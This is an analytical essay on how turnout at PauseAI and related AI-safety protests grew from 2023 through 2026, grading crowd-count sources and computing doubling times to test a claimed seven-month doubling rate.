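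Among AI protests, ACLED's published summaries concentrate on those against data centres. Its *United States and Canada Overview* (May 2026) reports close to 75 such demonstrations so far that year, over 40% of them in April. It doesn't mention pause protests, though a short monthly overview had little reason to include a few marches in San Francisco.

Other trackers have size thresholds that would exclude the AI pause protests. For its climate protest tracker, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines a significant crowd in a free country as 10,000 people. PauseAI's protests from 2023 to 2025 probably drew fewer people than that in total.

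### The protests nobody counted

The ten protests with known turnout are a small sample of the 55, and may not be a fair one. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *Monthly Review* (2021) warns that protest data are rarely missing at random, because reporters and editors choose which events to cover and prefer some kinds to others.

Suppose a group holds five protests in one year, with 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30 people, and five of the same sizes the next year. In the first year, reporters count every crowd because the group is a novelty, and the average reported turnout is 15. In the second year, they count only the two largest crowds, and the average is 25. Average turnout appears to have risen by 67%, although actual turnout stayed the same.

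Adding up the known figures leads to the opposite mistake. The total falls by a third, from 75 people to 50, because the sum treats the three protests with no turnout figure as zeros. The Ash Center's *Contours of the George Floyd Uprising* acknowledges this problem in the Crowd Counting Consortium's totals.

Small PauseAI protests may well be missing from the record, especially the later ones. In May 2023 reporters wrote about two men at a table and five people in Brussels, partly because a protest against AI was new and its small size made a good story. By 2025 a protest by five people was no longer news. Organisers also have reasons not to report low turnout, and a protest that nobody attended may leave no trace except the announcement.

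Some larger crowds are missing too, perhaps including London's in October 2023, but a crowd of 200 is much less likely to go unreported than a crowd of five. Comparing the largest known protest of each year is therefore more reliable than comparing averages or totals, if organisers put similar effort into each and had similar help from partners.

### How to grade a figure

The grades below depend on who produced each number and how. The margins are rules of thumb because nobody has tested estimates of pause protests against a careful count.

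| Grade | Where the figure comes from | How to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An outsider at the protest counted people one by one | Accept it | Volpicelli's 5 in Brussels |
| B | An outsider at the protest estimated the crowd | Allow a quarter either way | Gordon's "20 or so" in London, May 2024 |
| C | The organisers gave a number and made clear what it covers | Treat it as the upper limit, unless an outsider's estimate agrees | PauseAI's 25 in Amsterdam |
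| D | Nobody knows who counted, or the source uses a vague word | Turn it into a range | VentureBeat's "dozens" in San Francisco |
| E | Sign-ups, forecasts, "largest ever", or a number far from all the others | Do not use it as turnout | Extinction Rebellion UK's "thousands" in London |

A figure gets a higher grade if two people reached it independently, but not if ten articles repeat the same press release. It gets a lower grade if sources repeated it without saying what it counted, as happened with Pull the Plug's figure of 500.

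Any estimate of PauseAI's growth in London depends on the turnout at the DeepMind protest of June 2025. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* gives a figure of about 60 but does not name whoever counted, so the figure gets a D. Transformer's "a few dozen" also gets a D, and counts as 36 under the Crowd Counting Consortium's rules. That gives a range of 36 to 60. London's crowd peaked at 250 to 300 in February 2026, so it grew at least fourfold and perhaps eightfold in eight months. Part of that growth came from Pull the Plug.

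## Was growth to the end of 2025 flat, slow or accelerating?

Growth was probably slow. PauseAI UK has claimed that attendance at its protests doubled about every seven months. Some pairs of protests give roughly that rate, but others give doubling times of three months or five years. London's crowd was no bigger in February 2025 than nine months earlier, and the record turnout in June 2025 came right after a conference that had brought volunteers from several countries.

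### The seven-month claim

In June 2026, Miller wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the size of the group's protests had shown "(very) roughly exponential growth" since it began. An automatic summary below the post left out the "(very)". Miller has also spoken of a somewhat exponential path. The post was partly an appeal for donations, because PauseAI Global could fund the British group only until the end of that month.

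The post also gives a reason to expect such growth. Miller pictures a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI. A few need very little, and most need much more. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold, and some look for a group to join.

This is plausible but does not predict a constant doubling time. If the evidence starts four standard deviations below what the average person needs to become worried, and rises in steps of half a standard deviation, the number of worried people multiplies by about 7 at the first step, then by about 6, 5 and 4 at the next three. Each step adds more people than the last, but the percentage growth falls. Faster progress in AI could offset this by bringing the steps closer together in time, though it would take some luck for the two effects to cancel out for years. Miller also accepts that concern does not turn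 into organised action by itself.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, a commenter who had looked at the attendance data was unconvinced. The commenter thought turnout was the same in November 2023 and May 2024, surprisingly low in February 2025, and perhaps 75 at DeepMind in June 2025. Miller called these comments "basically valid" and replied that nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously. Miller said the main point was that the protests were growing and the growth was accelerating.

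Growth can be called accelerating if each increase in turnout is larger than the last or, in a stricter sense, only if the doubling time gets shorter. A crowd that goes from 10 to 20 to 40 at equal intervals meets only the first definition, because its growth rate stays at 100%.

### Working out a doubling time

Two counts and the time between them are enough to calculate a doubling time:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(later count / earlier count)

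Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The formula divides the elapsed time by the number of doublings between the two counts.

PauseAI protests drew five people in Brussels in May 2023 and about 60 in London in June 2025. That twelvefold rise, or 3.6 doublings, took 25.3 months, which gives a doubling time of about 7.0 months. This matches Miller's figure of seven months, although Brussels was not a PauseAI UK protest and Miller has not explained where the figure comes from.

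Turnout in London alone grew slightly more slowly. About 20 people protested there in May 2024, a figure that also appears in a WIRED report quoted by Slashdot, and 60 protested 13.6 months later. That is 1.6 doublings, so the doubling time is about 8.6 months.

Neither calculation uses London's earlier peak of fewer than 50 people. If that peak was 48, turnout at DeepMind was only 25% higher. The doubling time would then be 63 months if the peak was in October 2023, 42 months if it was in May 2024, and about 23 months if it was in November 2024. For the May date to be right, the reported count of 20 would have to be less than half the actual turnout.

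The table repeats these calculations for three possible turnouts at DeepMind. The published estimates range from 36 to 60, and 75 is the commenter's reading. The 75 figure deserves less weight because the commenter phrased it as a question and later in the same comment seems to use 40 for the same protest.

| Starting point | Starting count | Doubling time in months if 36 came to DeepMind | If 60 came | If 75 came |
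|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, DeepMind stall, May 2023 | 2 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Brussels, May 2023 | 5 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| London, UCL, May 2023 | About 6 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| London, May 2024 | About 20 | 16 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| London, February 2025 | About 20 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| London's earlier peak, if in October 2023 | 48 | No growth | 63 | 32 |
| London's earlier peak, if in May 2024 | 48 | No growth | 42 | 21 |
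| London's earlier peak, if in November 2024 | 48 | No growth | 23 | 11 |

The figure of 48 is close to the highest that "fewer than 50" allows. If the commenter is right that the crowds of late 2023 and May 2024 were the same size, and the reported 20 for May 2024 is also right, then only about 20 people protested in London in October 2023. The doubling time from that protest to the DeepMind protest would be 13 months instead of 63.

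### Why the rates differ so much

There are very few counts for London, and a growth rate can be calculated from any two of them whether or not there was a trend. A rise from 20 to 60 fits a doubling every 8.6 months, a gain of three people a month, or flat attendance until a conference was held in the city. Only counts taken in between could distinguish these patterns, and the only one, from February 2025, is again about 20. If attendance had doubled every seven months from May 2024, about 48 people would have been in Parliament Square that day.

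Miller calls the February protest an anomaly, because other work left little time to organise it, and adds that attendance is "always strongly correlated" with organising effort. The June DeepMind protest had an unusual amount of help, because its organisers had a training conference to draw on. Anyone who leaves out February for too little effort should therefore leave out June as well. London would then have only May 2024 and the undated earlier peak between the first week of protests and the end of 2025, which is not enough to measure growth.

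The turnout may partly reflect real growth, since organisers are part of a movement's strength and the group was able to organise a conference. But Miller began spending most of the working week on PauseAI UK at around that time, an increase that could happen only once. If that caused the jump in turnout, the jump is weak evidence about growth over the next seven months.

The estimated growth rate is also sensitive to small changes in the tiny crowds of May 2023. Intelligibberish used Brussels as the start in a section headed "From Five Protesters to Five Hundred". If two more people had come to Brussels, the doubling time to June 2025 would be 8.2 months instead of 7.0. Two more people at the DeepMind protest in June 2025 would have changed it by only about three days. The first three counted protests took place within six days of each other, but using each as the start gives doubling times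 of 5.2, 7.0 and 7.6 months.

A new group's early growth also almost always looks fast because the group starts so small. Going from two founders to 20 supporters is a tenfold increase, but the founders may only need to invite people they already know. The San Francisco crowd of October 2023, for example, seems to have come largely from the local AI safety community. Once a group has asked everyone its members know, it has to persuade strangers, which is harder.

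### A series of records

PauseAI has publicized its largest protests more than its others. A series of record turnouts can only rise or stop, however many small protests take place in between.

Some record turnouts would occur even without any growth. If turnout varied at random around a fixed average, the second protest would have a one in two chance of being the largest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. Over ten protests, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, counting the first protest as a record.

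London had ten known protests from May 2023 to June 2025, including the unofficial one at UCL. At least four set turnout records at the time: the DeepMind stall, UCL, the earlier peak and probably DeepMind in June 2025. That is not many more than the average of 2.9 expected if turnout had no trend. Without a trend, the last of ten protests would also have a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the June 2025 record is only weak evidence of growth, even before allowing for the conference.

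### Typical turnout

A better way to look for growth is to use every known PauseAI headcount, not just the records. Ten protests have one, including joint and unofficial protests. Taking "dozens" in San Francisco as 24 and the midpoint of the October 2023 estimate there, the counts are:

- 2023: 2, 5, 6 and 35
- 2024: 24, 20 and 12
- 2025: 20, 60 and 25

Median turnout rose from 5.5 in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, with most of the increase between 2023 and 2024. The rise from 20 to 25 implies a doubling time of about three years. The 2025 median would still be 25 if only 36 people had come to the DeepMind protest.

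Fitting a constant growth rate to all ten counts gives a doubling time of about 11 months, which is slower than Miller's figure but still fast. Almost all of that growth comes from the first week. Without the three counts from May 2023, the doubling time is four years, or about ten years if the DeepMind protest drew 36 people. If the "dozens" in San Francisco were actually 70, these later counts show no growth.

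These fits are rough because they mix cities and organisers and leave out the protests that nobody counted, which were probably small. If small crowds went unreported more often in later years, even the slow growth estimated since late 2023 is an overestimate. But only three of the seven later counts come from London, and a fit to seven points cannot rule out that turnout there was doubling in less than a year.

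San Francisco is the only other city with several counts, and its crowds shrank. If turnout there had doubled every seven months from October 2023, nearly 70 people would have come in May 2024 instead of about a dozen. The May protest was on a Monday morning, which explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### Other measures

The number of cities taking part in PauseAI's coordinated protest days grew quickly, then slowly. It rose from 7 in October 2023 to 14 in May 2024, a doubling time of 6.7 months, and then to 18 by February 2025, a doubling time of 25 months. The number of countries followed the same pattern, with doubling times of 6 and then 30 months. Without the two cities for which PauseAI gave no details in February 2025, the later doubling time for cities is almost four years. These counts are mostly of announced protests, so the rates describe the organisers'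 plans more than attendance. PauseAI held no more coordinated days in 2025.

The number of countries with PauseAI chapters appears to have grown much faster. PauseAI began in one country in May 2023 and had chapters in 13 by September 2025, a doubling time of 7.6 months. But that calculation starts from one, the smallest possible number, and no dated count from between those months has been found. In February 2026 PauseAI described itself as active in "more than 14 countries", so the number was not rising quickly at the end of the period.

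The Discord server grew at least as fast. It had about 140 members in May 2023 and had passed 2,000 by September 2025, a doubling time of about seven months or less. Joining a server takes little commitment, so this is weak evidence about turnout.

Stop AI's protests show no growth during 2025. The only headcount is 35 people in February, so headcounts can't give a growth rate. However, 75 people registered for that protest, and no other known registration page for the group's 2025 protests lists more than 42. February is an unusually high starting point because that protest was also about the death of Suchir Balaji. Registrations would show a rise if counted from January, when 18 people registered.

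| Measure | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known London protest | Fewer than 50 to about 60, by June 2025 | About 2 to 5 years if the earlier peak was 48 |
| Median known PauseAI headcount | 20 in 2024 to 25 in 2025 | About 3 years |
| Cities on coordinated days | 14 in May 2024 to 18 in February 2025 | 25 months |
| Countries on coordinated days | 13 in May 2024 to 16 in February 2025 | 30 months |
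| Countries with PauseAI chapters | 1 in May 2023 to 13 in September 2025 | 7.6 months |
| PauseAI's Discord server | 140 in May 2023 to 2,000+ by September 2025 | About 7 months or less |
| Stop AI registrations | 75 in February 2025, then 42 at most | No growth |

All the measures that start in May 2023, when PauseAI barely existed, show fast growth, while those that start a year later show slow growth or none. The simplest explanation is that PauseAI expanded quickly in its first year, mostly among people already worried about AI, and then more slowly.

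### Which reading fits best?

This section measures growth by the typical size of PauseAI protests from late 2023 to December 2025, comparing only protests that involved similar effort and had no conference attached. Growth counts as flat if this size changed by less than 10% a year, slow if it grew by more than that but took over a year to double, and accelerating if it doubled within a year or was clearly on its way to doing so.

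The most comparable protests suggest that growth was flat. Valentine Jones reported around 20 people in Parliament Square in February 2025, the same as for London in May 2024, and Amsterdam drew 25 in December 2025. The three protests span 19 months, and none was enlarged by a conference. An earlier London peak of 48 would even suggest that turnout had fallen before June 2025. But the February protest was, by Miller's own account, badly organised, and Amsterdam is a smaller city where PauseAI had probably never drawn 25 people before.

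The case for acceleration depends mainly on the DeepMind protest. A seven-month doubling time, starting from 20 people in May 2024, predicts 77 in June 2025, which is close to the commenter's figure of 75 and not too far from 60. If Miller is right about February, no London protest between those dates was a fair test of growth. The 100 registrations for DeepMind also suggest interest well beyond the usual 20 people, though some registrants must have been conference-goers. Miller argues that sign-ups show a similar trend to turnout, but no earlier London sign-up figures are available to check this before 2026.

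Even with favourable numbers, London's growth did not accelerate in the stricter sense of a rising percentage growth rate. Attendance rose from about 6 at UCL in May 2023 to 20 a year later, doubling every 6.7 months on average. From then until the DeepMind protest, it doubled every 8.6 months, or every 7.1 months if 75 people came, although the crowd gained more people than in the first period.

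Excluding visitors from outside London weakens the case further. Suppose, as a guess, that 45 of the 60 people at the DeepMind protest came from the conference and that a third of those 45 were Londoners. Then 30 of the protesters would have been from London, 50% more than in May 2024, which implies a doubling time of about 23 months.

That rate is close to the doubling time for cities on the coordinated days and not far from the one for median turnout. Slow growth therefore fits more of the evidence than flat or accelerating growth does. It is consistent with both a London crowd of 20 in a poorly organised month and a new record when the organisers had time and guests. It is also hard to refute with crowds this small. At a doubling time of two years, a crowd of 20 would grow to 26 after nine months, a difference that rain or a rival event could hide.

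The data to December 2025 only moderately favour slow growth. Reasonable odds are 55% for slow, 30% for flat and 15% for accelerating. These odds are a judgement rather than a calculation, and one good count could shift them. If a count showed that 45 people stood in Parliament Square in October 2023, flat would become the most likely reading. If it showed only 15, and most of the DeepMind crowd turned out to be Londoners, Miller's claim would look much more plausible.

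## Did turnout in 2026 match the claimed growth rate?

In 2026, London's turnout grew at roughly the rate Miller claimed, doubling every seven months, and may have grown faster. San Francisco's did not, because none of the later protests there with a known turnout was as large as the one in March. Neither city is a reliable test of the claim, because a partner helped PauseAI draw London's February crowd, and alarming news in September brought PauseAI a sudden wave of new supporters.

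### How much of the February crowd was PauseAI's?

Turnout in London grew from about 60 people outside DeepMind on June 30, 2025 to about 300 on February 28, 2026. That is a doubling time of 3.4 months, twice as fast as Miller claimed. But PauseAI called the first protest alone and organised the second with Pull the Plug and other grassroots groups. Miller concedes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that 300 may therefore overstate the trend.

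If the two main groups were present in equal numbers, as Miller thinks, PauseAI's share was about 150 and its doubling time was 6.0 months. This assumes that nobody came for both causes. If 60 of the 300 did, each group would have had 180 supporters, and PauseAI's doubling time would be 5.0 months. One commenter guessed that Pull the Plug brought three people for every one from PauseAI, which would give PauseAI 75 people and a doubling time of about two years. The doubling time therefore depends far more on how the crowd is divided than on whether 250 or 300 people marched.

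A critic commenting on Miller's post put the number of people protesting specifically for a pause at 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, and doubted that this amounted to doubling every seven months. The average rate is close to that, with a doubling time of 7.4 months between London's 20 protesters in May 2024 and the 150 in February 2026. But none of the steps in the critic's series matched the average. The number didn't grow between the first two counts, and it rose from 40 to 150 in the final eight months.

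Excluding conference visitors makes the jump look even more sudden. If only 30 of the people at DeepMind were Londoners, as guessed earlier, and PauseAI's 150 in February were all local, the local crowd grew fivefold in eight months. But some of the February marchers may also have been visitors, since PauseAI had held its Brussels conference that month.

### The march of November 21

If 300 people had marched in February and turnout doubled every seven months, about 710 would have marched on November 21, almost nine months later. The critic had similarly projected 600 by October. In the same post, Miller set a goal of holding a London protest at least twice as large as February's, around the same time as a big speaker event.

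Mills reports that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on November 21, which would exceed the forecast by 40%. But Mills mentions the figure in passing, in an article about the Extinction Rebellion march held two weeks later, and does not name the city or say who counted.

The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* that PauseAI organised a march in London from the BBC's headquarters to the entrance of Downing Street. The article is dated November 22, but Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026) was online by 9:15 p.m. London time on Saturday, November 21, so the march almost certainly took place that day. Haberler gives the same organiser and route but may well have taken them from Anadolu, so it is not clearly an independent source.

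The article is a better source than Mills because the agency's reporter filed from London with several photographs of the march. But it describes the crowds at both this march and the February one only as "hundreds", so readers cannot tell from it whether the crowd had grown.

Mills adds that PauseAI called the rally its largest to date. If so, at least 300 people came. The figure of 1,000 probably came from PauseAI too, so it is best treated as an upper limit. The doubling time since February depends on the actual turnout and on how much of February's crowd should be counted.

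| Turnout on November 21 | Doubling time if all 300 in February count | Doubling time if only PauseAI's 150 count |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | No growth | 8.7 months |
| 500 | 12 months | 5.0 months |
| 700 | 7.1 months | 3.9 months |
| 1,000 | 5.0 months | 3.2 months |

The right-hand column is probably fairer. Anadolu Ajansı names PauseAI as the only organiser, and Pull the Plug was about to hold its own march. Doubling every seven months from 150 people would give about 360, and PauseAI probably exceeded that. But some of Pull the Plug's supporters may also have come in November, and not everyone there had come to call for a pause. One placard read that it was still not too late to regulate, and the speakers asked the government for stricter rules.

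### San Francisco peaked in March

On March 21, Stop the AI Race led a march from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Tech Newsday reported nearly 200 protesters. David Krueger, who gave a speech there, suggests a slightly smaller crowd in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. He recalls sitting in a park afterwards with "another fifty or so people" from the march, "along with another hundred or so others".

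The hundred could be marchers or other people in the park, but they were more likely marchers, since Krueger later writes that the park held "hundreds and hundreds" of people, far more than the march. That reading gives about 150 marchers. His footnote limits "largest" to AI safety protests, and he assumes that people with other motives, such as opposition to data centres, have held larger ones.

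The campaign marched again on Saturday, July 11, this time from OpenAI to Anthropic, and reportedly drew more than 100 people. Its next known protest, on a Thursday morning in September during the last day of a large software conference, reportedly drew only about two dozen (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On October 20, KQED also found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office during the walkout called by Irreplaceable.

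The last column of the table shows how many people would have come if the March crowd, assumed to be 150 to 200, had doubled every seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Seven-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, March 21 | March past three AI companies | 150 to nearly 200 | |
| Saturday, July 11 | March from OpenAI to Anthropic | Reportedly more than 100 | 220–290 |
| Thursday, September 17 | Rally at Dreamforce | Reportedly about two dozen | 270–360 |
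| Tuesday, October 20 | Walkout at OpenAI | About two dozen | 300–400 |
| Saturday, November 14 | Further action | No figure found | 330–430 |

Turnout did not grow across this series. The September and October rallies were on working days, so their turnout is weak evidence of how many people would have joined a Saturday march, and July is the only fair comparison with March. "More than 100" could mean 110 or 180, but a reporter who saw 220 people would probably have written "more than 200".

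Protest turnout in the city did grow between 2025 and 2026. About 35 people joined Stop AI's protest outside OpenAI in February 2025, and between 150 and 200 marched thirteen months later, which implies that turnout doubled every five or six months. Krueger's account helps explain why the growth came in one step. Most of the marchers seemed to already believe that AI was quite likely to kill everyone, but had stayed away from earlier protests such as PauseAI's. Virtually all of them knew someone else who was going, and a new campaign can bring out such people quickly.

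Online support was a poor predictor of turnout at these protests. Members of QuitGPT, a campaign to stop using AI tools, joined the March protest. According to Tech Newsday, the campaign has reported millions of pledges. Even if every marcher had come from QuitGPT, they would have been at most one in 10,000 of those who pledged.

### Fifty places in one day

The October walkout looks more impressive by number of locations. Activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses, nearly three times the 18 cities on PauseAI's list for February 2025. Several campuses may be in the same city, so the number of cities could be well below 50.

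If every place had drawn two dozen people, 1,200 would have taken part, which is over four times the highest estimate for any of PauseAI's coordinated days. San Francisco is home to OpenAI and has an experienced local campaign, so many of the other crowds were probably smaller. If the average was eight people, the total would be 400.

KQED reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions founded this network, Irreplaceable, which launched only in August. One protester in San Francisco carried a placard to demand water for people instead of data centres. The walkout shows that a broad coalition could organise protests in many places within three months, but because PauseAI did not build the network, the walkout does not extend the trend in PauseAI's own city counts.

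### London and Stockholm on December 5

Two weeks after PauseAI's march, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through London. That march also went from the BBC to Downing Street, so readers could easily mistake reports of the two marches for reports of one.

The organisers wanted regulation, not a pause. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* gave misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as reasons to march. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Some marchers surely also wanted a pause, but nobody has estimated how many.

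The December march therefore adds nothing to the count of pause protesters, but it helps to estimate how February's crowd was divided. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion could bring out hundreds of people without PauseAI organising, so plausibly about half of the 300 marchers in February had come for Pull the Plug. Counting all of February's marchers and none of December's would bias the trend downwards, because Pull the Plug's supporters would be included in the February figure but missing from later ones.

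The protest in Stockholm on the same day does count. Several hundred people gathered on Medborgarplatsen, a central square, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). PauseAI's Swedish chapter organised the protest and demanded a pause in developing the most advanced AI systems until they can be made safe.

Techkoll's article is an AI-written summary of other reports, and it takes the crowd size from the news site Omni, which cited Swedish media. Nobody has published an exact count, but even 200 people would be eight times PauseAI's Amsterdam crowd of December 2025. Stockholm was also on the list for February 2025, but with no known turnout, so its growth rate cannot be calculated. The Stockholm protest is still some of the best evidence that PauseAI's larger crowds in 2026 were not confined to London, since Techkoll mentions no partner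 organisation.

### What changed during the year?

The clearest change came in September. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and newspapers were reporting that AI agents had hacked companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. A few months earlier, PauseAI had been receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month.

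Signing up may have meant only leaving an email address. If at least 20,000 people signed up, a November crowd of 1,000 would have been at most 5% of them, even if everyone in it was a new supporter. Many of those who signed up probably lived far from London.

According to Foot, PauseAI also protested at Downing Street that week, on Tuesday, September 15. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) reports a protest there on the Wednesday. This was probably the same event, and Foot, who interviewed Miller there, is more likely to have the right day. Neither article gives a headcount, so it is unclear how many people the news brought out before PauseAI had two months to organise a march.

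The news alone did not draw large crowds. San Francisco's protesters had heard the same warnings, but only about two dozen came to OpenAI in October. London's November march was on a Saturday and had an experienced group behind it. A count from San Francisco's Saturday action on November 14 would help separate the effect of the news from that of the day of the week.

Miller largely ran PauseAI UK alone until mid-2025. A year later, the chapter had a deputy director, Matilda da Rui, and several volunteers who were starting local groups around the country. It had also launched Catalyse, an online platform that offers volunteers a list of tasks and a path to larger projects. All this cost around £100,000 a year. By Miller's account, turnout depends heavily on organising work, so the extra staff and volunteers could explain a good part of the larger crowds. The larger crowds therefore don't necessarily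 mean that the public's willingness to protest was doubling at a steady rate.

Coalitions mattered most in February. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI Global's chief executive, told that crowd, "We do not agree on everything", and listed labour, democracy and art among their concerns, according to Transformer. Including these concerns brings in people who would never have come to a protest about extinction, but it can also put others off. Sloan joined the July march in San Francisco because its demand was narrow. No survey has asked marchers whether they would have come for a pause alone, so the effect of wider demands on turnout is hard to assess.

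### What 2026 says about the years before

The table compares actual turnout with two forecasts, both starting from the 20 people at the London protest in May 2024. The first forecast assumes Miller's doubling time of seven months. The second assumes a doubling time of two years, which is typical of the slow growth that best fitted the evidence to the end of 2025.

| London protest | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 2 years | PauseAI's turnout |
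|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 48 | 26 | About 20 |
| June 2025 | 77 | 30 | 36–60, with conference visitors |
| February 2026 | 170 | 37 | 75–180 |
| November 2026 | 400 | 48 | 300–1,000 |

Slow growth clearly did not continue. Even the lowest figures for 2026 are at least double what slow growth would have predicted. Miller's rate comes much closer, and at the end of 2025 it would have given better forecasts for London than a cautious reading of the evidence.

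That does not prove that turnout had been doubling every seven months all along, because a group that grows slowly for two years and then jumps can reach the same size as one that grows steadily. A London count from the second half of 2025 could distinguish the two, since steady growth would have produced a crowd of 80 to 140, but PauseAI UK held no street protests in those months. The turnout of 25 in Amsterdam that December can't substitute for a London count.

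November's turnout is a particularly weak test of the earlier trend. In September, Miller told Foot that the group had grown "pretty steadily" for three years along an exponential curve, and that everything had then changed within a week. If so, the size of the November crowd mostly reflects the effect of that week. February's march came before that change, but the comparison depends on how the crowd is divided, and PauseAI UK had gained a nearly full-time director and a partner in the preceding eight months.

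The 2026 turnout should still make accelerating growth a little more likely. Before 2026, the probabilities were about 15% for accelerating growth, 55% for slow growth and 30% for flat. Suppose crowds as large as those of 2026 were twice as likely if growth had been accelerating as if it had been slow or flat. The probability that growth was already accelerating by the end of 2025 then rises to 26%, while slow growth falls to 48% and flat growth to 26%. The factor of two is a judgement. It would be higher if February's larger crowd had come without a new partner, and lower if most of PauseAI's 150 marchers turned out to be Pull the Plug supporters.
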